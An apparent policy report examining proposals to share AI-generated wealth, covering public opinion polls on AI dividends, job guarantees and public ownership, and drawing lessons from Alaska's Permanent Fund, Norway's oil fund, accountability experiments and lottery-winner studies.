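The main difficulty with compensating people who lose jobs to AI is explaining why they deserve more help than people who lose jobs in other ways. A translator whose clients switch to AI and a shop assistant whose shop closes because of online retailers are equally blameless and may be equally poor. Anyone who thinks society should make up for bad luck has reason to help both. A government would also have to prove what caused each loss, a problem the United States faced for decades with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their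 jobs because of foreign trade. A scheme based on job losses would also give nothing to a graduate whom nobody hires because AI does the entry-level work.

Defenders of compensation can answer that AI may displace many people at once, when other jobs are scarce, and that it creates a large gain that could be used to pay them. This is a good argument for helping quickly, but it also justifies helping the shop assistant looking for work in the same bad market.

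Money may not replace what displaced workers lose, either. Survey respondents chose between a society that guarantees jobs, with shorter hours and better conditions, and one that guarantees an income. Fifty-two percent chose jobs and 39 percent chose income, with 9 percent undecided. Even in North America, where the organisers describe the split as essentially even, 47 percent chose jobs and 41 percent chose income. Those who chose jobs mostly mentioned identity, purpose and contact with other people. They probably had better jobs in mind than the ones people have now, because only 27 percent of all respondents said their current job met their own definition of a good one.

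People disagreed more about the reasons for preferring jobs than about the choice itself. Only 10 percent of Buddhist participants agreed that a guaranteed income would breed laziness and corruption, compared with 75 percent of Indonesians. Both groups must have been small in a sample of this size, but chance is unlikely to explain a 65-point gap.

### Payment for data

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and several economists, including Glen Weyl, have argued since the 2010s that supplying data is a form of work. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), they describe how technology companies treat data as a by-product of free services, to be collected without payment. They argue that paying for data would give people a share of the gains and a reason to supply better data.

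The most serious problem is that one person's data is worth almost nothing. A simple model shows why. Suppose the value of an AI system grows with the logarithm of the number of people, *n*, whose data trained it:

V = a · ln *n*

The last person to contribute adds about *a*/*n* in value. If the company pays each of *n* people that amount, it pays *a* in total, while the system is worth *a* · ln *n*. With a billion contributors, ln *n* is about 20.7, so together they would receive about 5 percent of the value, or less than $5 each for a system worth $100 billion. The exact numbers depend on the logarithm, but the result is similar whenever each additional person's data adds much less than the data that came before.

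People who supply data could get more by bargaining together, because an AI company would have no system if all of them refused to supply it. But their union would have to decide how to divide the money, and most of the system's value couldn't be traced to particular members. If the union paid every member the same amount, the result would be much like sharing a common inheritance, except that people who had never put anything online would get nothing.

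The organisers conclude from the 13 percent that few people see themselves as unpaid data workers. That is hard to judge because the option was about personal data that companies had used without consent, which suggests photos and browsing histories more than novels or software. A novelist might well have chosen shared human knowledge instead. In total, 59 percent chose one of the two reasons about what AI was made from, and 32 percent chose the one about what it does to jobs.

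### Need comes first

When asked about an actual fund, most respondents prioritized need. This departs from the inheritance argument, since heirs normally receive their shares whether they are rich or poor. Sixty-four percent thought a fund should first serve the poorest regions, even if AI had not caused their poverty, and 65 percent wanted to launch it where need was greatest, even if that slowed distribution. If the budget was limited, 55 percent preferred to give more to fewer people in real need.

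By Fabre's figures, about 625 million people live in low-income countries. If the $100 billion went only to them, each would receive $160, almost 13 times the equal share. Someone could believe, without contradiction, that the money belongs to everyone and that the poorest should get theirs first. But if the fund never grew large enough to reach anyone else, the payments would be hard to distinguish from ordinary aid.

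Respondents wanted the fund's management to change as it grew. When it was just starting, 52 percent preferred a small team of experts, while 69 percent wanted a large representative council once it operated worldwide. Still, more respondents wanted council members chosen for their expertise (48 percent) than by election (34 percent) or government appointment (11 percent).

### Public services or cash?

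Two results seem to contradict each other on whether people prefer public services or cash. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57 percent of respondents chose free public services, such as healthcare, education, transport and housing, while direct cash came last at 10 percent. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67 percent chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9 percent chose government grants or better public services. At least 24 percent of respondents must have given both of the popular answers, since 57 and 67 add up to 124.

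The organisers suspect that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to deliver them. Some of the responses support this. Most respondents (56 percent) distrusted their government to do what is right, and corruption was the most common worry about an AI fund, at nearly 49 percent. Sending cash directly to people involves fewer intermediaries.

But governments usually run schools and hospitals, so people who distrusted their government should also have been wary of public services in their own community. At least 13 percent of respondents distrusted their government and still chose those services. Support for services also varied little between regions, which is surprising if it depends on trust in governments that differ so much. Distrust can't explain all of the support for cash either. Even if everyone who distrusted their government had chosen cash, another 11 percent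 of the sample would have chosen it for a different reason.

The wording may explain more, because one question was about what people want for their community and the other was about how a distant organisation should deliver help. Someone in Nairobi could sensibly want a free hospital and also think that a global fund should send money instead of trying to run hospitals in a hundred countries. The options in the community question were also unequal, since free healthcare, education, transport and housing together are worth far more than most cash payments people would imagine. Even someone who trusts their government completely could therefore consistently give both answers.

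Researchers could check part of this with the organisers' published data. If distrust matters, the 27 percent who trust their government should have chosen cash from the fund less often than the 56 percent who don't. A better test would randomly vary who delivers the help while keeping the community and the amount of money the same. Until somebody runs that test, neither figure is a good guide to whether people would prefer an AI dividend to better services.

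### Who should own the machines?

People could also share AI wealth by owning part of the technology. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. The most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of those machines. Even more respondents wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more favourable to private ownership, but more of them still preferred broad sharing.

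Unlike a payment, a share can fall in value and may give its owner a vote. A government can also cancel payments more easily than it can take shares away from millions of people. It isn't clear whether respondents had these differences in mind or simply thought equal ownership sounded fair.

Equality is also easier to accept in the imagined world, where almost nobody works. Most people there have no performance to reward, so meritocrats have little reason to favour one citizen over another. Engineers and investors are still very visible today, so the same respondents might divide shares in existing AI companies less equally. The Americans in this survey, like the respondents to Global Dialogues, preferred guaranteed jobs to a basic income, so they did not see owning machines as a full substitute for work.

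The most popular answer also gives the machines to "every citizen", which leaves out people in other countries. That limit is natural in answer to a question about the future of American society, but it doesn't follow from the idea that AI is built on human knowledge.

### Sharing across borders

Many Global Dialogues respondents live in countries that would gain from a global fund, so their answers don't show what people in rich countries would give up. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) provides better evidence on this, though not about AI. It uses a 2021 survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries and a later survey of another 8,000 in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom.

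In the five Western countries, 69 percent of Americans and 84 percent of Europeans supported a global tax on millionaires. The median respondent wanted 30 percent of the revenue to go to low-income countries. If the $100 billion fund were divided that way, each person in those countries would get $48. If the rest were split among the 1.42 billion people in high-income countries, each would get about $49. The two amounts are probably close by coincidence. The 6 billion people in middle-income countries, including almost everyone in India, Brazil and China, would get nothing.

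How much people give depends on how researchers ask the question. When Fabre had people in rich countries divide the revenue of a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave an average of 17.5 percent to public services in low-income countries, slightly less than the 20 percent each use would get in an equal split. Of these respondents, 87 percent gave those services something.

Most people supported sharing even after learning that it would cost them money. Fabre and colleagues described a scheme that would make polluting companies pay for carbon emissions and divide the revenue equally among all the world's adults. They told respondents in the five Western countries that a typical person there would lose money, and 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Europeans still supported the scheme.

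Some people may have said yes to seem generous. To check, the researchers showed respondents a list of policies and asked only how many they supported. Some lists included the scheme and others did not, so the difference between the average counts showed how many people supported it while keeping each person's answer private. Support measured this way was not significantly lower than support measured by the direct question. When respondents could sign a petition whose results would go to their head of state's office, support fell by 7 points in Europe and did not change significantly in the United States.

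Fabre's later survey covered 12,001 people in 11 high-income countries. Among respondents who were not indifferent, 74 percent accepted a wealth tax that sends 30 percent of its revenue to low-income countries. Acceptance fell only to 68 percent if just some countries took part. That is encouraging for an AI fund, since the countries with large AI companies are unlikely to all join at once.

People in these countries shared more out of duty than guilt. Most agreed that helping countries in need is the right thing to do, but only a minority thought that rich countries had a historical responsibility to help or would benefit from it in the long run. They may therefore prefer sharing AI wealth as a common inheritance to sharing it as repayment for data that companies took.

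According to Fabre, a 2025 survey by Cappelen and colleagues found worldwide support for a coordinated tax on billionaires, though people underestimated how popular it is. Fabre also found that the median respondent underestimated support for the climate scheme in their own country by 16 percentage points. Politicians may ignore such policies partly because voters think other voters oppose them.

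They may also ignore them because few voters care very much. When Fabre let people write freely about their concerns, they mostly mentioned the cost of living and almost never global inequality. If an AI fund's $100 billion came from American companies, sharing it with the whole world instead of only with Americans would cut each American's payment from $294 to $12.50, which would make the global fund easy to campaign against.

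## Which ways of sharing AI wealth do people support, and how firmly?

For much of 2026, American pollsters asked whether AI companies should pay new taxes, hand over shares or finance jobs, and most people supported most of these proposals. But it is easy to say yes to a pollster, and the answers don't show which proposal people would choose if they could have only one, or how many would still agree after hearing an objection.

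### Half of the companies' stock

The most widely reported figure, from the polling company Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), is that 69 percent of Americans want AI companies to give half their stock to the public. That figure is based on 849 of the 1,690 adults surveyed, who read that a senator had proposed legislation requiring AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The other 841 read the same question with Bernie Sanders named as the senator, and 64 percent supported the proposal.

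Verasight's margin of error is 2.8 points for the whole sample, which implies about 5 points for the difference between the two halves, so the 5-point drop could be chance. Republican support fell more when Sanders was named, from 59 to 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). But support also fell from 81 to 69 percent among people under 30, who seem less likely to oppose him, so some of the change in these small groups is probably chance.

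The lack of a "not sure" option matters more. Respondents could only support or oppose the transfer, strongly or somewhat, and 69 percent supported it, including 48 percent who chose "somewhat". Verasight gave the same people a "not sure" option when it asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, and 35 percent chose it. If 35 percent had also been unsure about the stock transfer, drawn proportionally from supporters and opponents, support would have been about 45 percent and opposition about 20 percent. Supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by two to one, but they would not have been a majority.

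According to TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, the word "forced" can sway people's answers, and they might respond differently if the question set out the trade-offs. Verasight used the milder word "require", but it did leave out the trade-offs. Respondents did not hear critics' arguments that the plan would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Schena (2026) adds that creating such a fund would require many hard choices.

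Some respondents would also pay for the transfer themselves. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a collection of polls from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 38 percent of Americans had a retirement or other investment account. Someone with $50,000 in such an account, a tenth of it in companies that must give up half their stock, would lose about $2,500 without compensation. A pollster could explain this in one sentence, and it would be useful to know how many people still supported the transfer afterward.

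But personal grievance can't explain most of the support. Only 25 percent of Verasight's respondents said AI companies had made their own finances worse. Even if all of them backed the transfer, roughly 44 percent of respondents backed it without reporting such harm.

### Jobs or cash?

On March 11, 2026, Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans to choose between pairs of statements about AI and the economy. The table shows the share who chose each statement, with the more popular one first.

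| Choice | Everyone | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government should ensure new jobs / give people money directly | 54% / 17% | 57% / 21% | 51% / 13% |
| Help workers even if it limits tech profits / encourage innovation even if it eliminates jobs | 58% / 20% | 67% / 15% | 50% / 24% |
| Hold tech companies financially responsible for lost jobs / let them profit as the market allows | 55% / 24% | 64% / 18% | 46% / 30% |
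| Pay for worker protection with a tax on AI companies / with a tax on fortunes above $50 million | 49% / 27% | 47% / 33% | 50% / 20% |

People preferred jobs to money by 37 points, and the lead was large among both parties' voters. But one option promised "good-paying jobs", while the other offered money so that people could "meet their basic needs". Many people would rather have a good salary than a subsistence payment, whatever they think about the dignity of work. Blue Rose also didn't mention that the government might struggle to create millions of good jobs, or what they would cost.

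A survey by Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on how they treat workers and the public, seems to point the other way. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 65 percent of respondents, including 75 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans, said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Nearly every group's first choice for sharing that wealth was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, but the youngest respondents preferred measures such as public ownership stakes and retraining. Just Capital published these results without the sample size or the exact questions, so the details deserve less trust than those from Verasight or Blue Rose.

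Cash was also popular when people chose from a list of policies. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, people ticked every policy they would ask their representatives to adopt. A dividend for all Americans, paid for by taxing AI companies and data centres, came first with 39.9 percent, just ahead of free retraining with 37.3 percent. Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing. No policy got a majority, though the dividend might well have got one in a yes-or-no question. People skim lists and tick what stands out, so 40 percent on a list and 69 percent on a single question can reflect similar levels of enthusiasm.

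The results may be consistent because the polls asked different questions. Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from losing their jobs, which may have led people to favor providing jobs, while Just Capital asked how to share wealth, which may have led them to favor payments. Someone could want both a job guarantee for displaced workers and a dividend for everyone, and see no conflict unless there was too little money for both.

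Workers who fear displacement seem to want help getting through the transition more than money for sitting it out, judging by a poll by the Milken Institute and the Harris Poll described in Fortune (2026). One proposal they supported was wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they have to take a worse-paid job. If the insurance covered half the loss, a clerk whose new job paid $15,000 a year less would receive $7,500.

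### How much cash?

Polls that compare jobs with a basic income rarely state the size of the income. The magazine The Argument found that voters would support far-reaching measures, such as a jobs guarantee or a basic income, if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. But one of its journalists pointed out that people's answers depend on whether they imagine a basic income of $50,000 a year or $15,000.

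Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked workers how large a guaranteed income, as a percentage of their current salary, would persuade them to leave their job. Most would leave for an income equal to their full salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 percent.

The income people would need to leave their jobs depended on what they valued about their work. About a quarter worked mainly for the pay, and half of this group would leave for 70 percent of their salary or less. A third worked mainly because they found the job meaningful, and their median was 80 percent. Workers motivated by status had the lowest median, 60 percent, apparently because many hoped to start a business or find another job once they had the income.

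Someone who earns $60,000 and would quit their job for 70 percent of that, or $42,000, would accept the $50,000 basic income and refuse the $15,000 one. In a poll that mentions only "basic needs", the same person would probably choose the job and count as valuing work more than money.

This doesn't make the preference for jobs an illusion. If a fifth of workers would turn down a raise to stop working, cash alone can't compensate everyone, and Jacobs found them at every level of income. Leaving by choice, while friends and neighbours still work, is also easier to imagine than being laid off along with them. But part of the 37-point lead for jobs surely comes from comparing a good job with a small payment. (Google DeepMind, an AI developer, supported the study, and Jacobs works there as well as at Oxford.)

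In the survey on a world without paid work, Ramamurti reports that people who voted for the Democrats in both 2020 and 2024 leaned more towards a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters preferred a jobs guarantee.

### The pollster's influence

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, criticised Blue Rose's polls in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It objected that Blue Rose emphasised the 69 percent who thought an AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, but gave little prominence to the finding that 44 percent were optimistic about AI's future and 41 percent pessimistic. Blue Rose had also tested how much political videos increased support for Democrats, including an advertisement which claimed that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. ITIF found no credible basis for that figure.

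The advertisement probably didn't affect the answers in the table, since it seems unlikely that the same people watched it first. But it shows that Blue Rose was looking for messages that would help one party, and a firm with that aim may word other questions to suit it. For example, the statement about holding companies responsible also included the view that they should not make "unlimited profits", so someone who wanted companies to compensate workers but opposed any cap on profits had no good answer.

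Blue Rose's own polls show how much wording can matter. When Blue Rose asked whether people were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, optimists led by 3 points. When it asked about the long-term impact of AI on society, 18 percent were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic, so pessimists led by 21. The 24-point difference may come from the subject of the question or from the answers offered, since 29 percent were unsure in the second case.

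### Seventy-nine policies, with an opponent

The August 2026 survey by CSAIP, the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, shows how well policies survive criticism. Once respondents had read the short arguments for and against a policy, Blue Rose asked them to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP subtracts the percentage opposed from the percentage in favour to get net support. Since the two add up to 100, a policy with net support of *N* has the backing of

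50 + N/2

percent of respondents. Net support of +40 means 70 percent in favour, and +15 means 57.5 percent.

Asking people after they have read arguments for and against a policy is a stricter test of support than a one-line question. Suppose 50 of 100 people support a new AI tax when they first hear of it, 20 oppose it and 30 are unsure. Net support is +30, so the tax looks popular. After reading both arguments, ten supporters switch to opposing it, and the unsure split ten in favour and twenty against. Now 50 people support the tax and 50 oppose it, so net support is zero.

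Of the 79 policies, 61 kept positive net support, including 48 with at least +15 and 12 with at least +40. For comparison, the 69 percent in Verasight's question about the stock transfer corresponds to about +38, but those respondents had not heard a case against it.

After the arguments, measures for workers, such as retraining and help for people displaced by AI, had significantly more support than taxes, income support or ownership schemes. CSAIP notes that taxes and ownership schemes are the least familiar ways of dealing with AI disruption. The one-sentence objection may be the only criticism of them a respondent has ever heard, so it could have a large effect. A long campaign could therefore change support for them in either direction, whereas most people already have an opinion about job training.

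In CSAIP's counts, general economic policies had majority support much more often than policies that mention AI. Of the 48 policies that mention AI, 31 had majority support. Of the 31 that don't, 30 must have had it to reach the total of 61, assuming CSAIP counted majorities after the arguments throughout. Mentioning AI may not be what lowered support, because the AI policies probably included more of the unfamiliar taxes and ownership schemes. But the result gives politicians a reason to present help for displaced workers as ordinary economic policy.

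The organisation has an interest in finding support. One of its founders writes in *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity* that the group hopes to lobby Congress for ideas it can show are popular. The founders include the pollster David Shor and a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations. A sympathetic sponsor could produce high scores unintentionally by writing weak opposing arguments. But CSAIP also reported that 18 policies failed and that ownership schemes did worse than training, results that a campaigner for redistribution would be unlikely to invent.

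Even this test let respondents support every policy, as if one tax on AI companies could pay for them all. A stricter version would ask each respondent to divide $100 billion among retraining, wage insurance, a dividend and a public fund, then tell them what each amount would buy. Pollsters could also ask whether respondents would pay for part of the package themselves.

### What happens when people learn more

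If opinions about AI are weak, new information should change them easily. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation from a fictitious politician, or no statement.

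Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading a pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and a balanced one raised it by 4.0, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These changes are modest, and a majority wanted intervention whichever statement they read. Results were similar in all three countries.

The effects on support for specific policies were less predictable. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, which included a higher minimum wage, a universal income and better unemployment benefits. Perhaps thinking about AI and the economy makes people want more protection. If so, question order would affect the results of ordinary polls too. Verasight, for example, asked about the stock transfer after questions on lost jobs, cyberattacks and AI systems that humans can't shut down.

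The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. About 43 percent said they would sign an online petition on AI policy, but only about 3 percent did when given a link. Most people probably had little basis for a strong opinion, since fewer than a quarter knew that language models work by prediction rather than by fixed rules or by copying the human brain.

Seeing AI do their work seems to affect people's opinions differently from political messages. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Anelli and others in which workers watched videos of language models performing the main task of their own job. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for traditional redistribution, which may be because the workers thought first about restraining the machine's owner.

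*Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), the published version of the study in which British adults tried generative AI, reports that the experience increased support for "activating" social policy, which helps people into work through measures such as training. The paper suggests that the participants, who felt no more at risk themselves, were thinking of others who might lose out. This is consistent with the American preference for jobs, though Britain has a different welfare system and the experiment did not ask people to choose between a job and a payment.

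### Which preferences hold up

Support for making AI companies pay appears in both parties and in several poll formats. Trump voters chose a tax on AI companies over a tax on large fortunes by 50 percent to 20. The cash payment that came first in Just Capital's poll also depended on a tax on AI profits. But taxes did worse than help for workers in CSAIP's test. Making companies pay seems most popular when people know what the money is for.

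The preference for jobs is also fairly firm as a response to job loss. It appears in American polls by different organisations and, by a narrower margin, in the Collective Intelligence Project's worldwide survey. It is much weaker as a general rule for sharing AI wealth, since dividends come first in some polls and most workers would leave their jobs for a large enough income.

Support for public ownership depends more on how the question is asked than support for other measures does. People favor equal shares in the machines when they imagine a world without work, and public ownership of half the companies' stock when they hear nothing about the cost. Ownership schemes lose support relative to job measures once people hear arguments against ownership. The 69 percent is the figure in these polls most likely to change with the question, so it is weak evidence of a mandate.

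Most respondents have not yet suffered the losses these polls ask about, so the polls could understate support as well as overstate it. A pollster at The Argument compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right. If AI displaces millions of workers, people who now "somewhat" support a dividend may come to demand one.

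## What happened when a real windfall reached a whole population?

Oil and gas money is the closest real comparison to AI wealth, because nobody made the oil or gas and the sums are large enough to change a government's budget. Some places have shared this money for decades, so we can see how people treat a payment once they are used to it, which polls about AI can't show.

### Alaska pays everyone the same

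Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The fund receives and invests at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income. The state may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The first deposit was $734,000. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund has grown to $91.9 billion, or about $153,000 for each of the nearly 600,000 people who receive a dividend.

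Alaska first planned to pay residents unequally. A 1980 law would have given them $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, so a newcomer would have got $50 and the longest-standing residents $1,050. Alaska defended this partly as a reward for what residents had contributed over the years. The US Supreme Court struck the law down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) for discriminating against newer residents. The state then paid everyone $1,000, so the equal payments resulted from the court's ruling as much as from Alaskans' sense of fairness.

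A state law also contains a formula for the dividend:

D = (0.5 × 0.21 × *S*) / *N*

*S* is the fund's net income over the last five years and *N* is the number of eligible residents. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of those years, *S* would be $25 billion, and 600,000 eligible residents would get $4,375 each.

The Legislature itself set the 2026 dividend at $1,000 and added $200 to help with energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

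### The dividend against the budget

Alaska followed the formula until oil revenue collapsed in the mid-2010s. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, and a year later the state's highest court ruled that politicians did not have to follow the formula. Since 2018 the state has drawn roughly 5 percent of the fund's average value each year to pay for both public services and dividends.

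Alaska is famous for the cash it pays residents from its Permanent Fund, but it now spends most of the money it draws from the fund on government. The draw for the current budget year was $4.0 billion, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026). A $1,000 dividend for 600,000 people costs about $600 million, or 15 percent of that. Splitting the whole draw equally would give each person about $6,700.

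The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000. The dividend has survived for over forty years, but prices have more than tripled in that time, so $1,000 now buys less than a third of what it did then.

Alaskans have strongly defended the dividend when politicians asked them about it directly. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent rejected using part of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget, even though the proposal would have paid dividends first. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he campaigned for full dividends. When he made deep cuts to public services the next year, opponents began a campaign to recall him. Many Alaskans evidently wanted both the dividend and the services, but the state has had no personal income tax since 1980 to help pay for them.

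These votes are better evidence that people are attached to the dividend than that they think it is fair, since a person can vote to keep $1,000 without thinking about whether equal shares are fair. The fairness argument is clearest in the dispute over cuts. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) argues that cutting dividends to fund the government hurts middle- and lower-income families most. Suppose the state cuts the dividend by $1,000 per person. A family of four loses $4,000, which is 8 percent of an income of $50,000 but only 1 percent of an income of $400,000. An income tax that raised the same amount would usually take more from the richer family. But this calculation leaves out the services the money funds, and poorer families may depend more on public schools and clinics.

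Future residents also have a claim, but those not yet born can't vote on how the state uses the fund's earnings. The fund earned $8.2 billion in the last budget year, and for the second year in a row the state moved none of it into the protected principal (Alaska News, *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion*, 2026). Inflation therefore reduces what the principal is worth.

### Norway spends through the state

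Norway's government puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests only abroad. Under a 2001 rule, the government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, now about 3 percent a year. That money goes into the national budget alongside tax revenue, and citizens receive no dividend from the fund.

Norway's oil fund was worth around $2 trillion in 2025, or more than $350,000 for each of the country's 5.6 million people. Three percent a year comes to about $60 billion, or nearly $11,000 per person. Norwegians receive this as hospitals, schools and pensions, and as lower taxes than those services would otherwise require.

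Norwegians divided money more equally than Americans did in the spectator experiments. Yet Alaska pays its residents equal amounts of cash and Norway pays none, so a preference for equality doesn't seem to settle the choice between cash and services. Someone who wants equal outcomes may even prefer services, because sick and poor people can gain more from them than from an equal payment. Two cases can't prove much, especially since Norway already had a large welfare state when the oil money arrived, while Alaska had few residents and a legislature that many voters did not trust with the money.

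### Does the money feel like theirs?

Norwegians don't receive the $11,000 directly, while Alaskans get a payment every year. Political scientists have tested whether such differences affect how closely people watch their government. An old theory holds that people guard tax money more closely than oil money, which they let governments waste, because they paid the taxes themselves.

Laura Paler's experiment in Indonesia, published in 2013, gives this theory some support. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports that paying a simulated tax made people feel more strongly that the government's budget was theirs. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) adds that Paler's participants were more willing to monitor tax money to prevent misuse. Once they heard that officials had misused money, though, they were about equally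 concerned whether it came from taxes or natural resources.

*On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018), a larger study, found no difference. Interviewers told 3,653 Ghanaians and 3,186 Ugandans about a large sum of money expected in the next few years. They randomly varied whether the government would receive it from oil, taxes or foreign aid, or whether it would be aid to charities and other organisations outside the government. People could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or donate some of their payment for taking part to watchdog groups.

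About half the participants in each country signed the petition in their own name, and about half donated. They did so just as often when the public money came from oil or aid as when it came from taxes. *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes* (2019), the published version, suggests that people in both countries already feel that all public money is theirs. It also points out that value-added taxes are hidden in prices, so people may not notice how much they pay. Nobody in this experiment had to hand over any money, which may be why it did not reproduce the Indonesian result.

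The experiments in *Owning It* tested whether a few words could make a windfall feel like one's own. In Kampala, Uganda, 1,032 people played a game as citizens, each paired with a leader who divided 10 units of money between the leader's own "salary" and the citizen. Before seeing the division, each citizen named the smallest transfer they would accept. If the leader gave less, the citizen paid 1 unit and the leader lost 4. Citizens gained nothing from this except the satisfaction of punishing a greedy leader.

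| Source of the leader's money | What was different for the citizen | Change in the smallest transfer the citizen accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Earned 10 units and paid 5 in tax, which the researchers doubled | +0.42 compared with windfalls |
| Oil | Heard that 5 of the 10 units were their own share | +0.44 compared with the other oil versions |
| Oil | Heard that oil money is meant to belong to all Ugandans | Almost none |
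| Aid | Heard that 5 of the 10 units were their own share | +0.40 compared with ordinary aid |

These changes are modest, since citizens demanded between 4.3 and 5.4 units on average. But telling people that part of the money was theirs had about the same effect as taxing them, while telling them that it belonged to everyone had no effect. If this holds for AI, a statement showing each person's share will make people more watchful than the slogan that AI belongs to humanity.

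De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues also surveyed 2,514 Ugandans. For some, interviewers worked out how much oil or aid money their household would have received in an equal split, then asked what they would have bought with it. Among the household heads the researchers analysed, the exercise raised the sense of ownership by about a third of a standard deviation, but it did not significantly increase political actions such as contacting officials or paying for information about government spending.

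People may also find it harder to see windfalls as their own money than to see taxes that way. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado et al. (2024) found it easier to change people's sense of ownership over taxes than over the mining money.

### Two days of discussion in Tanzania

Some economists recommend Alaska's system for poor countries with new oil or gas, because a government can't waste money it has already paid out. Tanzania was a good place to ask the public about this because in 2010 it discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual GDP.

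Sandefur and colleagues polled 2,001 adults across Tanzania. They showed 702 of them a half-hour video on the arguments for different policies, then invited 401 of those viewers to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam in April 2015. The 370 who came discussed the options in small groups and questioned experts. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned people from all three groups again: those who were only polled, those who also saw the video, and those who were also invited to the event.

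Among those invited to the event, support for paying the gas money directly to households fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, and support for spending it on social services instead of infrastructure rose by about as much. People wanted to spend the money soon rather than save it, and two days of discussion did not change this preference. The video alone had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

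The discussion might have changed minds because people thought harder, or because they deferred to the experts. Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the researchers could check whether a group's leader or majority had swayed the others. They found no sign of this. They couldn't rule out the experts' influence in the same way, because everybody heard the experts. Tanzanian policymakers opposed cash payments, and participants moved towards their view.

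The first poll also helps test whether Global Dialogues respondents preferred cash from a global fund because they distrusted government. In Tanzania, people who trusted the government less were no more likely to support cash payments. Poorer people were much more likely to support them, and payments aimed at the needy were among the most popular versions throughout.

A proposed cash dividend can lose support when people discuss what else the money could buy. Alaskans have heard the same arguments for decades and still defend theirs, perhaps because giving up a payment feels worse than never getting one. Their support is therefore poor evidence that people elsewhere would choose cash over services, but it suggests that a dividend would be hard to abolish once it started.

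### What unearned money does to the winners

People who receive money they didn't earn may become more willing to share because they have seen how much luck matters, or less willing because they now have more to lose. Researchers can use lotteries to test this, since chance decides who gets the money.

Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues (2024), in *Pocketbook Politics*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players, most of whom had won prizes of different sizes 5 to 22 years earlier. The survey invitation did not mention lotteries. Each $100,000 won increased people's opposition to taxes on capital by 0.044 standard deviations. They disliked taxes on wealth, property and inheritance more, but their views on redistribution hardly changed, and they didn't become more convinced that success comes from hard work.

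Self-interest is the most likely explanation. If Sweden brought back its old wealth tax, the winner of a $100,000 prize could owe up to about $800 a year. An American study of 342 winners by Doherty et al. likewise found that winners were more hostile to estate taxes but that their broader views changed little.

British lottery winners seem to have changed their views more than Swedish ones. In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) followed the same people over time and found that larger wins moved them towards the Conservative Party. Winners also agreed more that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth. But about 95 percent of the wins were below £500, so the result depends heavily on 541 larger ones. The data also don't show how many tickets people bought. Timing could explain part of the difference between the countries,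 because the British survey recorded opinions soon after the win and the Swedish researchers found signs that the effect fades.

An AI dividend would probably have a much smaller effect. A payment of $1,000 a year for 40 years is worth about $27,000 today at the 2 percent discount rate that the Swedish study used for prizes paid in instalments. By the study's estimate, that would shift opinion on capital taxes by about 0.012 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A dividend also would not make people richer relative to their neighbours, as a lottery prize does, because everyone would receive the same amount. Giving people shares instead of payments might have a larger effect, because lottery winners objected most to taxes on what they owned.

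### What oil has that AI lacks

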